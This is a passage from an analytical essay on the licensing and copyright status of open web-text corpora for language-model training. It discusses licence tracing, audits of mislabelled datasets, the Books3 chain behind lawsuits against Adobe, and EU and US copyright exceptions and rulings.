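| ODC-By plus Common Crawl's terms (FineWeb2) | Copy, change and share the database, also commercially | Share only under ODC-By, keep notices, add no restrictions; no abusive or illegal use | Rights in the texts; indemnity to Common Crawl |
| HPLT licence | Anything with the packaging | None for the packaging | Copyright and data protection law for every use |
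| LINDAT Web Crawl Licence | Research and development of language, search and document systems | Share only with other signatories; delete a document within 30 days of a request | All liability if copyright owners take action |
| Open Web Index Licence | Personal, non-commercial and research use | Credit the project; follow owners' terms and robots.txt; destroy copies if access ends | Obtaining permissions; indemnity to the project |
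| NewGenLTU OpenRAIL-D | Train models, develop language technology, make training datasets | Obey and pass on a long list of prohibited uses | Whether the dataset is suitable, and whether the licensor has title to it |

Unlike the other licences, the Lithuanian one covers "the Data" itself, including the content, but the university disclaims any warranty of title. The grant is effective only for texts that the university owns or has the owners' authority to license. For other texts, the licence's restrictions are also harder to enforce. A copyright licence can impose conditions because the user would infringe copyright without it. If somebody else holds the copyright, the university has to rely on contract or on its rights in the dataset as a whole, and people who receive a copy from another user may never have agreed to a contract.

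ODC-By doesn't allow added restrictions, so a builder couldn't put text from FineWeb2 under these terms anyway. Merging several upstream corpora multiplies such conflicts.

NVIDIA wrote its own agreement for its Nemotron-CC datasets and accompanies it with the argument that copyright protects expression, not facts, and that fair use protects transformative uses of a work. If that argument holds for training, users don't need a licence to train on the texts. But courts decide whether it holds, and NVIDIA cannot settle that through a licence.

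### What "open-source policies" leave out

Shen and colleagues write that following the open-source policies of their sources limits ethical risks. "Open source" is a loose description here. *Open Data Commons Attribution License v1.0*, a catalogue entry from Germany's Helmholtz research centres, lists ODC-By as a data licence that is not approved by the Open Source Initiative, the body that approves open-source software licences. More seriously, a dataset builder can follow such a licence exactly and still leave most of the ethical questions unanswered.

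An open licence on a web corpus doesn't cover the authors' copyright in the underlying text, and some owners are asserting theirs against Common Crawl itself. Southern (2026), in *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*, reported that the publishers' association Digital Content Next had sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop collecting publishers' content and remove protected material from its datasets. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, covered the same demand. The letter doesn't prove infringement, but it shows that these owners don't accept that Common Crawl's terms settle the rights to their text.

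Websites also have their own terms. Ponsford (2026), in *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping*, describes publishers who are adding contracts to their site terms to allow crawling only for search. Someone who downloads a dataset never visits the site or sees those terms. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024) raises the same problem for "do not train" signals, since people who use Common Crawl may not know that pages in it have them. ODC-By has no mechanism for telling them.

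*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) compared the licences on datasets with the terms of their sources and found that the sources' terms were often much more restrictive. Only 25% of the text datasets had a non-commercial licence, and another 19% had no licence or statement of intended use.

Privacy rights belong to the people in the text, so neither the publisher nor the author of a page can waive them. The ODC-By preamble warns users that they may have to clear such rights separately. Even a reputable public source can raise privacy problems. *ICJ-Graph* reports that its court records include testimony under cross-examination and detailed descriptions of people in cases about alleged atrocities. The records have not been screened or redacted, and the paper does not claim that releasing them is low-risk.

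A licence doesn't make illegal content legal. If a page defames someone or publishes stolen passwords, so does a licensed copy. Hugging Face acknowledges in *A FineWeb Datasheet* that a significant number of documents in the dataset could count as toxic or harmful, even though it filtered pages by web address. Most of those documents are probably lawful, but the dataset's licence doesn't distinguish them from any that aren't.

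Consent is a separate question from copyright, because people may have no legal way to stop a particular use of text they own and still not have agreed to it. Even an author who chose an open licence may never have thought about language models, as *The Common Pile v0.1* concedes. Authors who chose no licence have given even less indication that they agree. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, argue that the open web relied on an exchange in which publishers supplied content and platforms gave credit and sent visitors, and that AI companies have broken it, at times by ignoring site owners' access signals. Tumadóttir works for Creative Commons, the organisation that wrote CC0, so this criticism does not come from opponents of sharing.

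A community may have rules about its stories, songs or ceremonies that copyright doesn't recognise. A traditional story may have no known author, and the copyright on a missionary's transcription of it may have expired. A dataset builder could then publish the transcription without breaking any licence, but the community might still object that only certain people may tell the story, or only at certain times of year.

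### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition applies to AI systems and not to datasets as such, but it affects dataset builders because their users may want to call a model open source. To meet the definition, the model's developer must release the code, the parameters and "data information".

Data information has to be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It must describe all the training data, including its provenance and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list the public data and the data available from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get them. The developer doesn't have to publish the data. Critics of the definition objected because nobody can fully study or rebuild a system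 without its actual training data.

A team can therefore train an open-source model on FineWeb2 without redistributing any of its text, so the definition gives dataset builders no reason to republish text. They do have a good reason under the definition to keep careful records, because developers can't describe a text's provenance if nobody recorded it.

### Passing responsibility to the user

All five sets of terms in the table leave the user with legal work. Some of this is reasonable, because the law may depend on where and why the data is used. A builder in Oslo or Beijing can't know whether somebody will use it for a dictionary in Peru or a commercial chatbot in Texas. The user chooses the purpose and the place, so the user should check the rules. Disclaimers also allow small groups such as non-profits to release data, since only rich companies could afford to guarantee the rights in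 billions of pages.

A web corpus builder who disclaims warranties doesn't guarantee that the corpus works or that they had the right to distribute the text. Open-source programmers also disclaim warranties, and few people find that unfair, but they usually wrote the code themselves, so they are mainly declining to guarantee that it works.

Clearing rights is also impossible at full scale. A user who spent one minute on each document in DCAD-2000, without a break, would need more than 16,000 years. OpenWebSearch.eu expects its users to familiarise themselves with the content owners' terms and to obtain any necessary permissions. That is sensible advice for someone who wants ten pages, but the point of the project is to provide the whole index, and nobody who wants that will clear the rights to every page. The project must know this, since it didn't ask every owner either.

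For a small language the same duty may be manageable, since the text often comes largely from Bible sites and Wikipedia. A user training a model on one of these languages could quickly look up Wikipedia's licence and write to a Bible society and a few local websites. But the builder could write the same letters once and save every later user the trouble.

LINDAT tells users that it has no permission from copyright owners, which lets them decide whether to go ahead. It also requires them to bear all the liability if an owner takes action. This indemnity is harder to defend than the notice because it passes on to users a risk that LINDAT created by collecting and distributing the pages. A university library can insure itself against such a claim much more easily than a doctoral student.

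These clauses only divide responsibility between the publisher and the user. A novelist who finds her book in the corpus has not agreed to them and can still complain to both. The publisher remains responsible for copying the book and putting it online, whatever the clauses require of the user.

The problem grows when everyone in the chain does the same. Common Crawl leaves the rights in the pages to its users, the FineWeb2 team refers its users to ODC-By and Common Crawl's terms, and the DCAD-2000 team promises to follow its sources. Each step is understandable, but as a result nobody has checked the rights. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) notes that Common Crawl has only a handful of employees, and considers how to divide filtering between Common Crawl, the companies that build AI and dedicated intermediaries. Builders of derived datasets are already intermediaries in practice. They process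 every document, they have the computing power to do so, and their fixes reach everyone who uses their version.

How much a notice helps depends on what the builder has found out and passed on. HPLT's footnote names two laws that most European users already know about. *ICJ-Graph* explains which court rule makes the documents public, why that rule doesn't settle their reuse, and that the court claims copyright over its website. It asks for non-commercial use but says this is a request, not a licence, and its builders are seeking clarification from the court's registry. Users still have to decide whether to reuse the documents, but they can base the decision on this information. *ICJ-Graph* has only a few thousand court documents, and no one could write such a note for every site in Common Crawl, but a builder could do it for the hundred largest sites in each language.

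Builders also have evidence that their users lack. Websites often put a copyright notice or Creative Commons licence mark at the foot of the page. Text extraction probably removes most of these notices along with the menus, yet users are told to respect the owner's rights. The dataset still includes the web address, but a page that Common Crawl fetched in 2013 may no longer exist. Builders could have saved the notices when they had the whole pages.

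## Tracing licences through several layers of datasets

A team that merges existing corpora rarely has the original web pages, but it can still find out where each corpus got its text and on what terms. The work has five steps:

1. List every upstream corpus, with its version and the date of download.
2. Read the documentation of each one and list its own sources. Do the same for those sources, until every branch ends with a website, publisher or author who did not take the text from another dataset.
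3. Record the terms at each level: who set them, whether they cover the database or the texts, and what they require.
4. Look for conflicts, both among the sources and between each dataset's terms and those of the datasets it came from.
5. Drop any text that cannot go with the rest, move it to a separate file under its own terms, or correct its label.

*Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a program from LG AI Research that automates much of this tracing. The program starts at a dataset's web page, looks for its terms and sources, then repeats the search at each source. The team ran it on 3,612 datasets, most of them among the most downloaded on Hugging Face, and it found sources to trace for 2,086. The longest chain behind each of these averaged 2.2 steps, though one chain had 16.

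Professional lawyers took about 40 minutes per dataset, at a cost of $207, to find the sources and terms by hand. At that speed, tracing a corpus back through a hundred datasets would take about 67 hours. Ji and colleagues called a full check of MaLA's sources impractical. That is probably true of reading the texts, but looking up the terms is a much smaller job.

The lawyers also missed many sources. Kim and colleagues scored each lawyer by dividing the number of sources the lawyer correctly named by the number on either the lawyer's list or the reference list. The lawyers averaged 64% and the program 81%. The reference list came from five legal experts who pooled and discussed their answers, so people working together evidently find sources that one person overlooks. A builder would do well to have two people trace the same tree separately and compare their results.

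### Conditions that cannot be combined

Most web pages have no licence, but some of the sources in a merged corpus do, and it is often one of the Creative Commons licences. Each of these combines some of four conditions:

- Attribution (BY): anyone who shares the work must credit its creator, link to the licence and mention any changes.
- Share-alike (SA): anyone who publishes an adaptation must put it under the same licence.
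- Non-commercial (NC): nobody may use the work mainly to make money.
- No-derivatives (ND): people may share the work but not an adaptation of it.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, define a conflict as a duty under one licence that another licence prohibits. For example, an editor who blends a CC BY-SA encyclopaedia article with a CC BY-NC teaching text must publish the result under CC BY-SA, because the article's licence requires it. CC BY-SA allows commercial use, which the teaching text's licence forbids. The editor can't obey both licences, so they need extra permission from one of the authors.

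Jewitt and colleagues also built a tool that searches for licences that would resolve such conflicts. For each source *i*, it takes the set *L*ᵢ of licences that a derived work may have, then computes the intersection *L*₁ ∩ *L*₂ ∩ … ∩ *L*ₙ. If the intersection is empty, no single licence is valid, and the developer has to remove or replace at least one source. The tool found at least one valid licence for 86.4% of the conflicts in software applications, so developers could have avoided most of them by choosing a different licence.

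A corpus is easier to license than a blend, because under Creative Commons licences people may put separate works side by side without adapting them:

| Texts | Side by side in one dataset | Blended into one new text |
|---|---|---|
| CC BY and CC BY-SA | Allowed; each text keeps its licence | Allowed, under CC BY-SA |
| CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC | Allowed for non-commercial sharing; each text keeps its licence | Not allowed |
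| CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC-SA | Allowed for non-commercial sharing; each text keeps its licence | Not allowed, since each licence requires its own terms |
| CC BY-ND and any other | Allowed if the CC BY-ND text stays unadapted | Not allowed |
| A text without a licence and any other | Needs permission or a legal exception | Needs permission or a legal exception |

The middle column is useful only if people can tell which licence applies to each text. If a builder combines a million texts under four different licences in one file without labelling each text's licence, users are left to treat every text as if it had the strictest terms.

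Processing a text can also turn a copy into an adaptation. Under the current Creative Commons licences, translating a text creates an adaptation, and having a language model rewrite it most likely does too. Converting a file to another format does not, and cutting the menus from a web page probably doesn't either. Anyone who plans to publish machine translations of a corpus therefore has to leave out the texts under no-derivatives licences first.

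Share-alike can also apply to a whole database. In the EU, if a builder copies a substantial part of a CC BY-SA database into a new database that has its own database right, the builder must license the new database under CC BY-SA. ODC-By requires databases derived from an ODC-By database to keep that licence. A builder who wants to use substantial parts of both has to publish them as two separate databases.

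Comparing the duties and prohibitions in licences doesn't reveal a problem with a text that has no licence, because there are no terms to conflict. Yet nobody has permission to republish such a text. The builder should record "no licence found" for it, because a later user could mistake an empty field for an oversight.

### The licence tree of DCAD-2000

Shen and colleagues promise to follow the open-source policies of their sources. These are the sources, with the terms at each level:

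- FineWeb2 (47.5% of documents): ODC-By, plus Common Crawl's terms of use
  - Common Crawl: terms of use, but no licence for the pages
- New text from Common Crawl (39.3%): Common Crawl's terms of use
- MaLA (11.1%): ODC-By
  - CC100: made from Common Crawl
  - Glot500: a collection with many sources of its own
  - Bloom Library: Creative Commons licences that differ from book to book
  - Many other datasets, each with its own terms
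- FineWeb (about 2%): ODC-By, plus Common Crawl's terms of use

The licence terms for the database are nearly consistent. Three of the four sources use ODC-By, and Shen and colleagues selected the new text from Common Crawl themselves. They could release all of DCAD-2000 under ODC-By with a link to Common Crawl's terms, as Hugging Face does for FineWeb2. But the dataset's download page has no section on licensing, although it has sections on statistics, usage, citation and contacts. To find the terms, a user has to read the ethics statement in the paper's appendix and then work out the sources' policies.

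Licences for the texts themselves are harder to trace. For example, the 16-word Ghotuo text shown as a sample on the download page came from Bloom Library through MaLA. Bloom Library is a website where people publish simple books for readers of minority languages. It is run by SIL, a Christian organisation that works on those languages. Whoever publishes a book there chooses its licence terms.

Shen and colleagues store 14 fields for each document. Nine hold the results of the cleaning, and the other five hold the text, a web address, a collection, a source and the original language code. For the Ghotuo text, the web address seems to be blank and the source is just "BLOOM Library". There is no field for a title, an author or a licence.

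This isn't enough for even the mildest Creative Commons licence, CC BY, which requires anyone who republishes the book to credit its creator. The record names only the library. If the book is under CC BY-NC, a company that downloads the text can't tell that it needs permission. If it is under CC BY-ND, someone has to decide whether extracting the words of an illustrated book without the pictures is an adaptation. Sixteen words may be too few for copyright to protect, but the record for a full-length story has the same fields.

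Licence terms are easier to meet for Wikipedia articles, on which many of the small languages depend. The text is under CC BY-SA, and Wikipedia accepts a link to the article as credit, so a record with a web address already has most of the information it needs. The builder would still have to mark the article as CC BY-SA. Otherwise, a user who sees only ODC-By on the dataset could adapt the article and publish the result without realising that it has to stay under CC BY-SA.

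Following its sources' policies therefore gives DCAD-2000 one workable licence for the database, but no single set of terms for the texts. Most of the texts have no known licence, and the rest have licences with differing conditions.

Most of this could still be repaired. The team can use the source field to find the Bloom texts, match them to the original books and restore the authors and licences. It could then move the non-commercial and no-derivatives books to separate files and drop any text it cannot match. A licence code needs only one byte per document, or about 8.6 gigabytes for the whole dataset, which is less than 0.02% of its size.

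*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) attaches a licence to each document in a collection of about two trillion tokens, all uncopyrighted or openly licensed. It classes DCAD-2000 and FineWeb2 as not open data because they are mostly crawled text whose licences are not all permissive. In a web corpus, the licence field would read "unknown" for most documents, but it would still let careful users pick out those with known licences.

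### How often labels are missing or wrong

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) was the first large attempt to check licence labels in this way. It traced more than 1,800 text datasets from 44 collections, MIT Sloan reports, mostly fine-tuning datasets, which developers use to adapt a model already trained on web text. More than 70% of the licences for popular datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face were unspecified. Of the Hugging Face licences analysed, 66% were in a different, often more permissive, category of use from the one the original author had chosen.

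The team also reduced the share of unspecified licences from 72% to 30%. In more than half of the unspecified cases, a licence existed but somebody had failed to copy it, so a dataset builder who finds an empty licence field has reason to keep looking.

Kim and colleagues checked whether datasets' own terms agree with those of their sources. Of 2,852 datasets whose terms allowed commercial use, only 605 (21%) could still be used commercially once the team accounted for the sources' terms. They also examined 25,266 direct links between a dataset or other product and one of its sources, and judged that 9,905 involved redistribution that broke the source's terms. In 8,268 of these, the source did not allow redistribution at all, and in the other 1,637 it allowed it only on conditions such as share-alike.

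The method behind the 21% is strict. The team scores each dataset, model or tool from 1 (most risky) to 5 on criteria such as whether a licence permits modification and whether the data includes personal information. For a dataset with sources, they take the lowest score on each criterion anywhere in its tree:

*R* = Σ *w*ᶜ · min *R*ᶜ(*d*)

Here *w*ᶜ is the weight of criterion *c*, and the minimum is taken over the dataset and every source *d* below it. A single low-scoring source can therefore lower the result, however little text it supplied.

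One of their examples comes from OpenBMB, the community that also publishes DCAD-2000. OpenBMB released UltraFeedback, a set of chatbot answers rated by OpenAI's model GPT-4, under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence. Based on that licence alone, UltraFeedback is in the third-best of seven risk classes. When its sources are included, it drops to the worst class, because some of its text traces back to Common Crawl and because OpenAI restricts how people may use GPT-4's output.

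Kim and colleagues put Common Crawl in the worst class, so their method puts any dataset made from it there too, and a careful web corpus scores no better than a careless one. Much of the 21% also depends on how cautiously the team treats web text, whose legal status courts are still deciding. The result is more convincing as evidence that labels often don't match sources than as a measure of how many datasets are lawful to use. LG publishes the findings in a free database. According to LG AI Research's *About NEXUS*, lawyers check them, but the lab does not guarantee their accuracy.

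Other audits have followed licences further, from datasets to the models trained on them and the software that uses those models. In a 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues collected records for about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face and traced popular models into about 136,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, developers had replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

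In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 232,270 complete chains from dataset to model to application. Of the chains that started with a permissive licence, 95.1% still had one at the application. Share-alike terms lasted that far in 739 of 15,678 chains, or 4.7%. The Wikipedia dataset has two share-alike licences, and of the 4,849 chains that started with it, only 86 kept both conditions. One popular model for comparing sentences has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three are share-alike. At least 1,656 applications use the model.

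These figures don't prove thousands of violations. A share-alike condition applies to adaptations, and it is unsettled whether a model is an adaptation of its training text. If it isn't, the developer may be free to choose another licence. A builder who copies documents from one dataset into another can't rely on this argument, because the new dataset contains the documents themselves.

The audits also cover only a small and possibly unusual part of the field, since just 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets. Their results depend on the sample. Both found that very few licences designed for machine learning, such as OpenRAIL, carried over from model to application, but the rate was 0.4% in the 2025 audit and 4.2% in the later one.

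More encouragingly, the later audit found that the most popular 10% of datasets without a declared licence account for 89.5% of the cases in which such a dataset is used in a model that does declare one. If the same is true of text corpora, adding a licence field to FineWeb2 or MaLA would help far more people than adding one to any of the datasets made from them.

Even a correctly labelled dataset may not include the licence text. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 1,015 datasets labelled with one of three common permissive licences and found that 96.5% lacked the full text. Only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the GitHub applications at the other end of the supply chains. They warn that such datasets may legally be under ordinary copyright, with no permission to reuse them. This may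 be too pessimistic, since a publisher who chose "MIT" from a menu would struggle to deny that it meant to permit reuse. But the permission depends on users keeping the copyright notice, which they can't do if the dataset never included one.

### From pirated books to a lawsuit against Adobe

Books3 is a collection of 196,640 books copied from Bibliotik, a private site where members exchange pirated e-books. Jewitt and colleagues recount in their study of complete chains that it circulated under an MIT licence label, although the rights holders had granted no rights to anyone.

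EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, included Books3 in The Pile, a large English training dataset it released at the end of 2020. In 2023 the company Together and its partners also included Books3 in RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA model. The chip company Cerebras then removed duplicates and low-quality text from RedPajama and published the remaining 627 billion tokens as SlimPajama-627B. Adobe used SlimPajama to train SlimLM, a series of small language models for phones.

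The Danish anti-piracy group Rights Alliance had Books3 taken offline in 2023. By then other teams had included the books in their own datasets, and removing the original did not affect those copies.

Elizabeth Lyon, who publishes guides for authors, sued Adobe in a federal court in California on 16 December 2025 (Law360, *Lyon v. Adobe Inc*, 2025). She proposed a class action on behalf of other writers. Adobe responded that it had used SlimPajama, an open-source dataset from Cerebras, according to TechRadar's *Adobe faces class action lawsuit after allegedly misusing authors work*. In February 2026 a second author, Arthur Kleiner, filed a similar suit. In *Kleiner v Adobe* (2026) he describes SlimPajama as a "copied, cleaned and deduplicated version" of RedPajama and traces the books back through it to Books3.

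The same judge took over both cases, and the plaintiffs consolidated their complaints. Adobe had filed its answer by mid-2026. That is the latest step listed in *lyon v adobe*, a page on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks such lawsuits. No court seems to have decided yet whether Adobe infringed copyright.

The dispute now extends beyond SlimPajama. In *Tanzer v Adobe Inc COMPLAINT May 18 2026* (2026), another plaintiff repeats the claim about Books3 and also alleges that Adobe and Nvidia obtained millions of books from pirate libraries for a joint project. *Nvidia Accused of Seeding Pirated Books via BitTorrent* (Faisal, 2026) reports that authors suing Nvidia in a separate case alleged on 24 November 2026 that the company had shared 250 million pages with Adobe. Nvidia argues that training on books is fair use.

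A fair use defence may not cover pirated copies. In a case against Anthropic, a federal court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies of them was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

To discover the problem, Adobe would have had to ask where the books came from. Following the terms of its sources would not have revealed it, because the label on Books3 was one of the most permissive there is. The books' origin was public, and tracing them from SlimPajama back to Bibliotik takes only three steps. Together and Cerebras could have traced them in fewer steps before releasing their datasets. They also put the text online for anyone to download, which, as far as is known, Adobe did not do with SlimPajama.

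## Whether copyright law allows web text to be republished

Cerebras put SlimPajama online, and Adobe trained models on it. Copyright law treats these as different acts, and most rulings about AI so far concern training. Take an article from a Slovak newspaper that ends up in an open corpus. Three things may happen to it:

- A builder copies it from the web or from Common Crawl, then cleans and sorts it.
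- A company or a university trains a model on the corpus, which involves copying the article again.
- The builder puts the corpus online, and anyone can then download the article.

A legal basis for copying web text doesn't automatically cover publishing it. Few web pages have a licence that allows republication, so a dataset builder usually needs one copyright exception to copy the text and another to publish it. The well-known exceptions deal with copying. No court seems to have decided yet whether a research group may publish a general web corpus in full.

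### What the EU exceptions allow

A text and data mining exception lets people copy protected works without permission for automated analysis. Directive 2019/790, the EU's most recent general copyright law, has two.

Article 3, *Text and data mining for the purposes of scientific research*, lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions such as libraries copy works to which they have lawful access, and copyright owners can't opt out. Whoever makes the copies must store them with "an appropriate level of security" and may keep them for research, including to check results.

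Article 4, *Exception or limitation for text and data mining*, applies to everyone, including companies. They may keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires. They can't use the exception if the owner has expressly reserved the rights, for example with a machine-readable opt-out on a website.

Both articles allow "reproductions and extractions", meaning copying from works and from databases. Neither mentions making the copies available to the public, which is a separate right in EU law. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) quotes the definition of that right, which applies when people can access the work "from a place and at a time individually chosen by them". A download link fits this description well.

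The omission looks deliberate. The EU database right covers both extracting a database's contents and making them public, but the 2019 directive included only extraction. Requiring secure storage would also make little sense if researchers could post the same copies on Hugging Face.

German law partly meets the objection that nobody can check a result without the data behind it. Under section 60d of the German Copyright Act, non-commercial researchers may give a clearly defined circle of people access to their copies for joint research, and may give individual outsiders access to check the quality of the work. They must end the access once the research or the checking is finished. A German university could therefore share a web corpus with its project partners and a journal's reviewer, but this rule wouldn't let it offer the corpus to everyone. Even LINDAT's arrangement, in which anyone who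 signs an agreement gets the data, might be too open.

Arguing that the text is already public doesn't help much either. In *Renckhoff* (2018), a travel website had published a photograph of Córdoba with the photographer's permission. A pupil at a German school downloaded it for a presentation, which the school then put on its own website. Anyone could already see the photo for free, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the school needed permission. Otherwise, people could have kept seeing the picture on the school's site even if the photographer had it removed from the travel site. More recently, *LG Hamburg* (Albrecht, 2026) reports that a court in Hamburg upheld all of a photographer's claims in a dispute about pinning a picture on Pinterest without permission.

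The Court of Justice is more lenient about links. People generally don't need permission to link to a page that its owner has made freely accessible, partly because the owner can still take the page down.

On a plain reading of these rules, HPLT's partners in the EU could probably copy and process web pages as researchers, but they needed permission to publish any copyrighted text. They don't have permission for much of that text, as Oepen and colleagues more or less concede.

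### Kneschke v LAION

The European case closest to an open web corpus concerns LAION, a German non-profit association that released a free dataset of 5.85 billion image–text pairs. According to CMS's *Germany's first judgment issued on the admissibility of AI training*, LAION started from a dataset made by someone else. It downloaded each image, used software to check whether the image matched its description, and kept the pairs that matched. It then published a link and a description for each pair, but none of the images. WIPO's *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* describes the result as a spreadsheet.

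In 2021 LAION downloaded a picture by the stock photographer Robert Kneschke from an agency's website. The agency's terms prohibited automated downloads. Kneschke sued LAION for copying the picture.

The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed his claim on 27 September 2024. The judges rejected LAION's argument that the copy was temporary (Wolters Kluwer, *German Regional Court (Landgericht) of Hamburg paves the way*), but accepted that Germany's research exception covered it. According to the headnotes in Pesch's *The case of LAION* (2025), making a dataset to give away is non-commercial "irrespective of any commercial use of the dataset by third parties".

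The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg confirmed the result on 10 December 2025 and went further. Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 2* (2026) reports that LAION could rely on the general exception as well as the research one. The judges considered making a dataset to be research because it is a methodical, verifiable procedure aimed at gaining knowledge. The general exception applied because the agency had written its refusal in ordinary prose, which Kneschke hadn't shown to be machine-readable in 2021. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025) points out that the case was about making the dataset. The judges did remark, however, that training on it would be research too.

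Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* adds that the judges counted the publication of the dataset as part of the research. This may not help publishers of text datasets, because LAION had published only captions and links to the photos. If it had published the photos themselves, the judges would have had to decide whether an exception for copying also allows people to make copies public. The captions are a better comparison with web text, since LAION republished them word for word, but Kneschke complained only about the copying of his photo.

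Kneschke appealed again, and the Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. According to *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report published by Unternehmen-Heute, the presiding judge stressed that only the dataset was at issue, whether or not anyone later trained on it. He confirmed that the download was a reproduction, so the remaining question is whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means analysing large amounts of data, while LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a model example of data mining.

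The court is due to announce its decision in the case between Kneschke and LAION on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), but it may refer questions to the Court of Justice first. A final ruling for Kneschke could threaten the copying that every corpus builder in the EU does. A ruling for LAION would mainly help builders who publish links instead of contents, as the RefinedGAW team does with its German university pages.

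### Chatbots and song lyrics

The Court of Justice's first case on generative AI arose when Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, recommended that it not answer the questions about training. There was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

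Szpunar discussed training anyway, though he called some of his views provisional. He treated copying works for training as reproduction. He asked separately whether the chatbot's answers reproduce an article and whether they make it available to the public. Both questions also apply to a corpus, but there is less doubt about the second, because a downloadable file containing the whole article plainly gives the public access to it, while people can argue about whether a chatbot's summary does.

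Munich judges have ruled on two cases brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians. In the first, which concerned OpenAI and song lyrics, the general mining exception covers copying to compile training data but not the training itself, according to a headnote in Gesetze Bayern (2025), a Bavarian legal database. An appeal is pending. In the second, against the music generator Suno, The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges found that offering the model to the public infringed copyright because people could get the original songs out of it. A web corpus that contains song lyrics gives people those lyrics directly. The rulings therefore support compiling a corpus but weigh against publishing one.

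### Fair use and redistribution

US law has no special exception for data mining, so dataset builders rely on fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market.

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training language models on books was fair use. Both found the purpose highly transformative, because a model does something different from the books it is trained on. That reasoning is harder to apply to a published corpus, which reproduces newspaper articles word for word. The corpus builder can argue that the purpose is research and that people don't download 50 terabytes of text to read the news.

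The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, considered a similar argument in *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018). TVEyes recorded television around the clock so that its clients could search for a topic and watch clips of up to ten minutes. Fox didn't object to the search feature. The judges found the service somewhat transformative but held that letting clients watch the clips was not fair use.

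The nature of the work helps builders a little, since most web pages are already published and many are factual. The amount used doesn't help them, because users of a corpus see the whole text. In 2015 the Second Circuit held that Google's scanning of millions of complete books to make them searchable was fair use, but the court gave weight to how much of each book the public could see, and Google's users saw short snippets.

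The effect on the market is harder to predict. A newspaper would lose few readers to a compressed data file, but it might lose companies that would otherwise pay for its archive. Both California judges refused to count lost fees for training licences because they thought copyright owners had no right to be paid for a transformative use. That reasoning may not protect a dataset builder who distributes complete copies.

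Both judges also treated distribution as a separate matter. In the Anthropic case, the judge allowed Anthropic to scan books it had bought, and noted no evidence that it had shared the scans with outsiders. In the Meta case, the judge ruled for Meta on training but left open a claim that it had distributed the authors' books while downloading them over BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders also upload to each other.

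A company can lose a fair use case even if it never publishes the text it copied. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, another appeals court, ruled that ROSS Intelligence had no fair use defence for training a legal search tool on case summaries from its competitor Westlaw. ROSS's users never saw the summaries. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that the judges distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the ruling may not matter much for chatbots. But a dataset builder who publishes the full text has less reason to expect a fair use defence to succeed than ROSS had.

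That same month, the US Justice Department sided with OpenAI, telling a New York court that training on publishers' work is fair use (Constantin, 2026, *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*). It argued that licensing costs would help foreign adversaries and leave training to the largest technology companies. The argument about large companies resembles the HPLT team's case for democratisation. The argument about adversaries would be an odd reason to let anyone publish a corpus, since people in every country could download it.

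Two other cases are closer to what a corpus builder does. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a federal court in Nevada held that Google could show users its stored copies of a writer's web pages. Google linked to the originals, kept the copies for only a few weeks and left out pages that their owners had marked as off limits. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), the Second Circuit held that the Internet Archive, which supplied crawls to HPLT, could not lend out complete scans of printed books. The Archive lost even though it is a non-profit and normally lent no more copies than it and its partners owned.

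A dataset builder can reasonably argue for fair use based on *Field v. Google*, especially for short factual pages and if the builder removes text when owners ask. But the comparison is limited because downloaded copies of a corpus don't expire as Google's cached copies did.

### Other countries

In the UK, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 allows people with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis in non-commercial research. They infringe copyright if they pass the copy to anyone else without the owner's permission.

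Japan's Copyright Act is more permissive. Article 30-4 allows people to use works for data analysis by any method, which can include giving a dataset to others. They lose this protection if they unreasonably harm the copyright owner or if part of their purpose is to let people enjoy the work itself. A dataset builder in Japan would probably have a good argument for supplying a corpus to AI developers, but a weaker one for publishing it on a web page where visitors can read the documents.

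Shen and colleagues built DCAD-2000 mainly in China, where the law lets researchers make a small number of copies of a published work but not publish them. Their ethics statement does not cite a copyright exception.

| Place | Copying to build a corpus | Training a model | Publishing the full texts |
|---|---|---|---|
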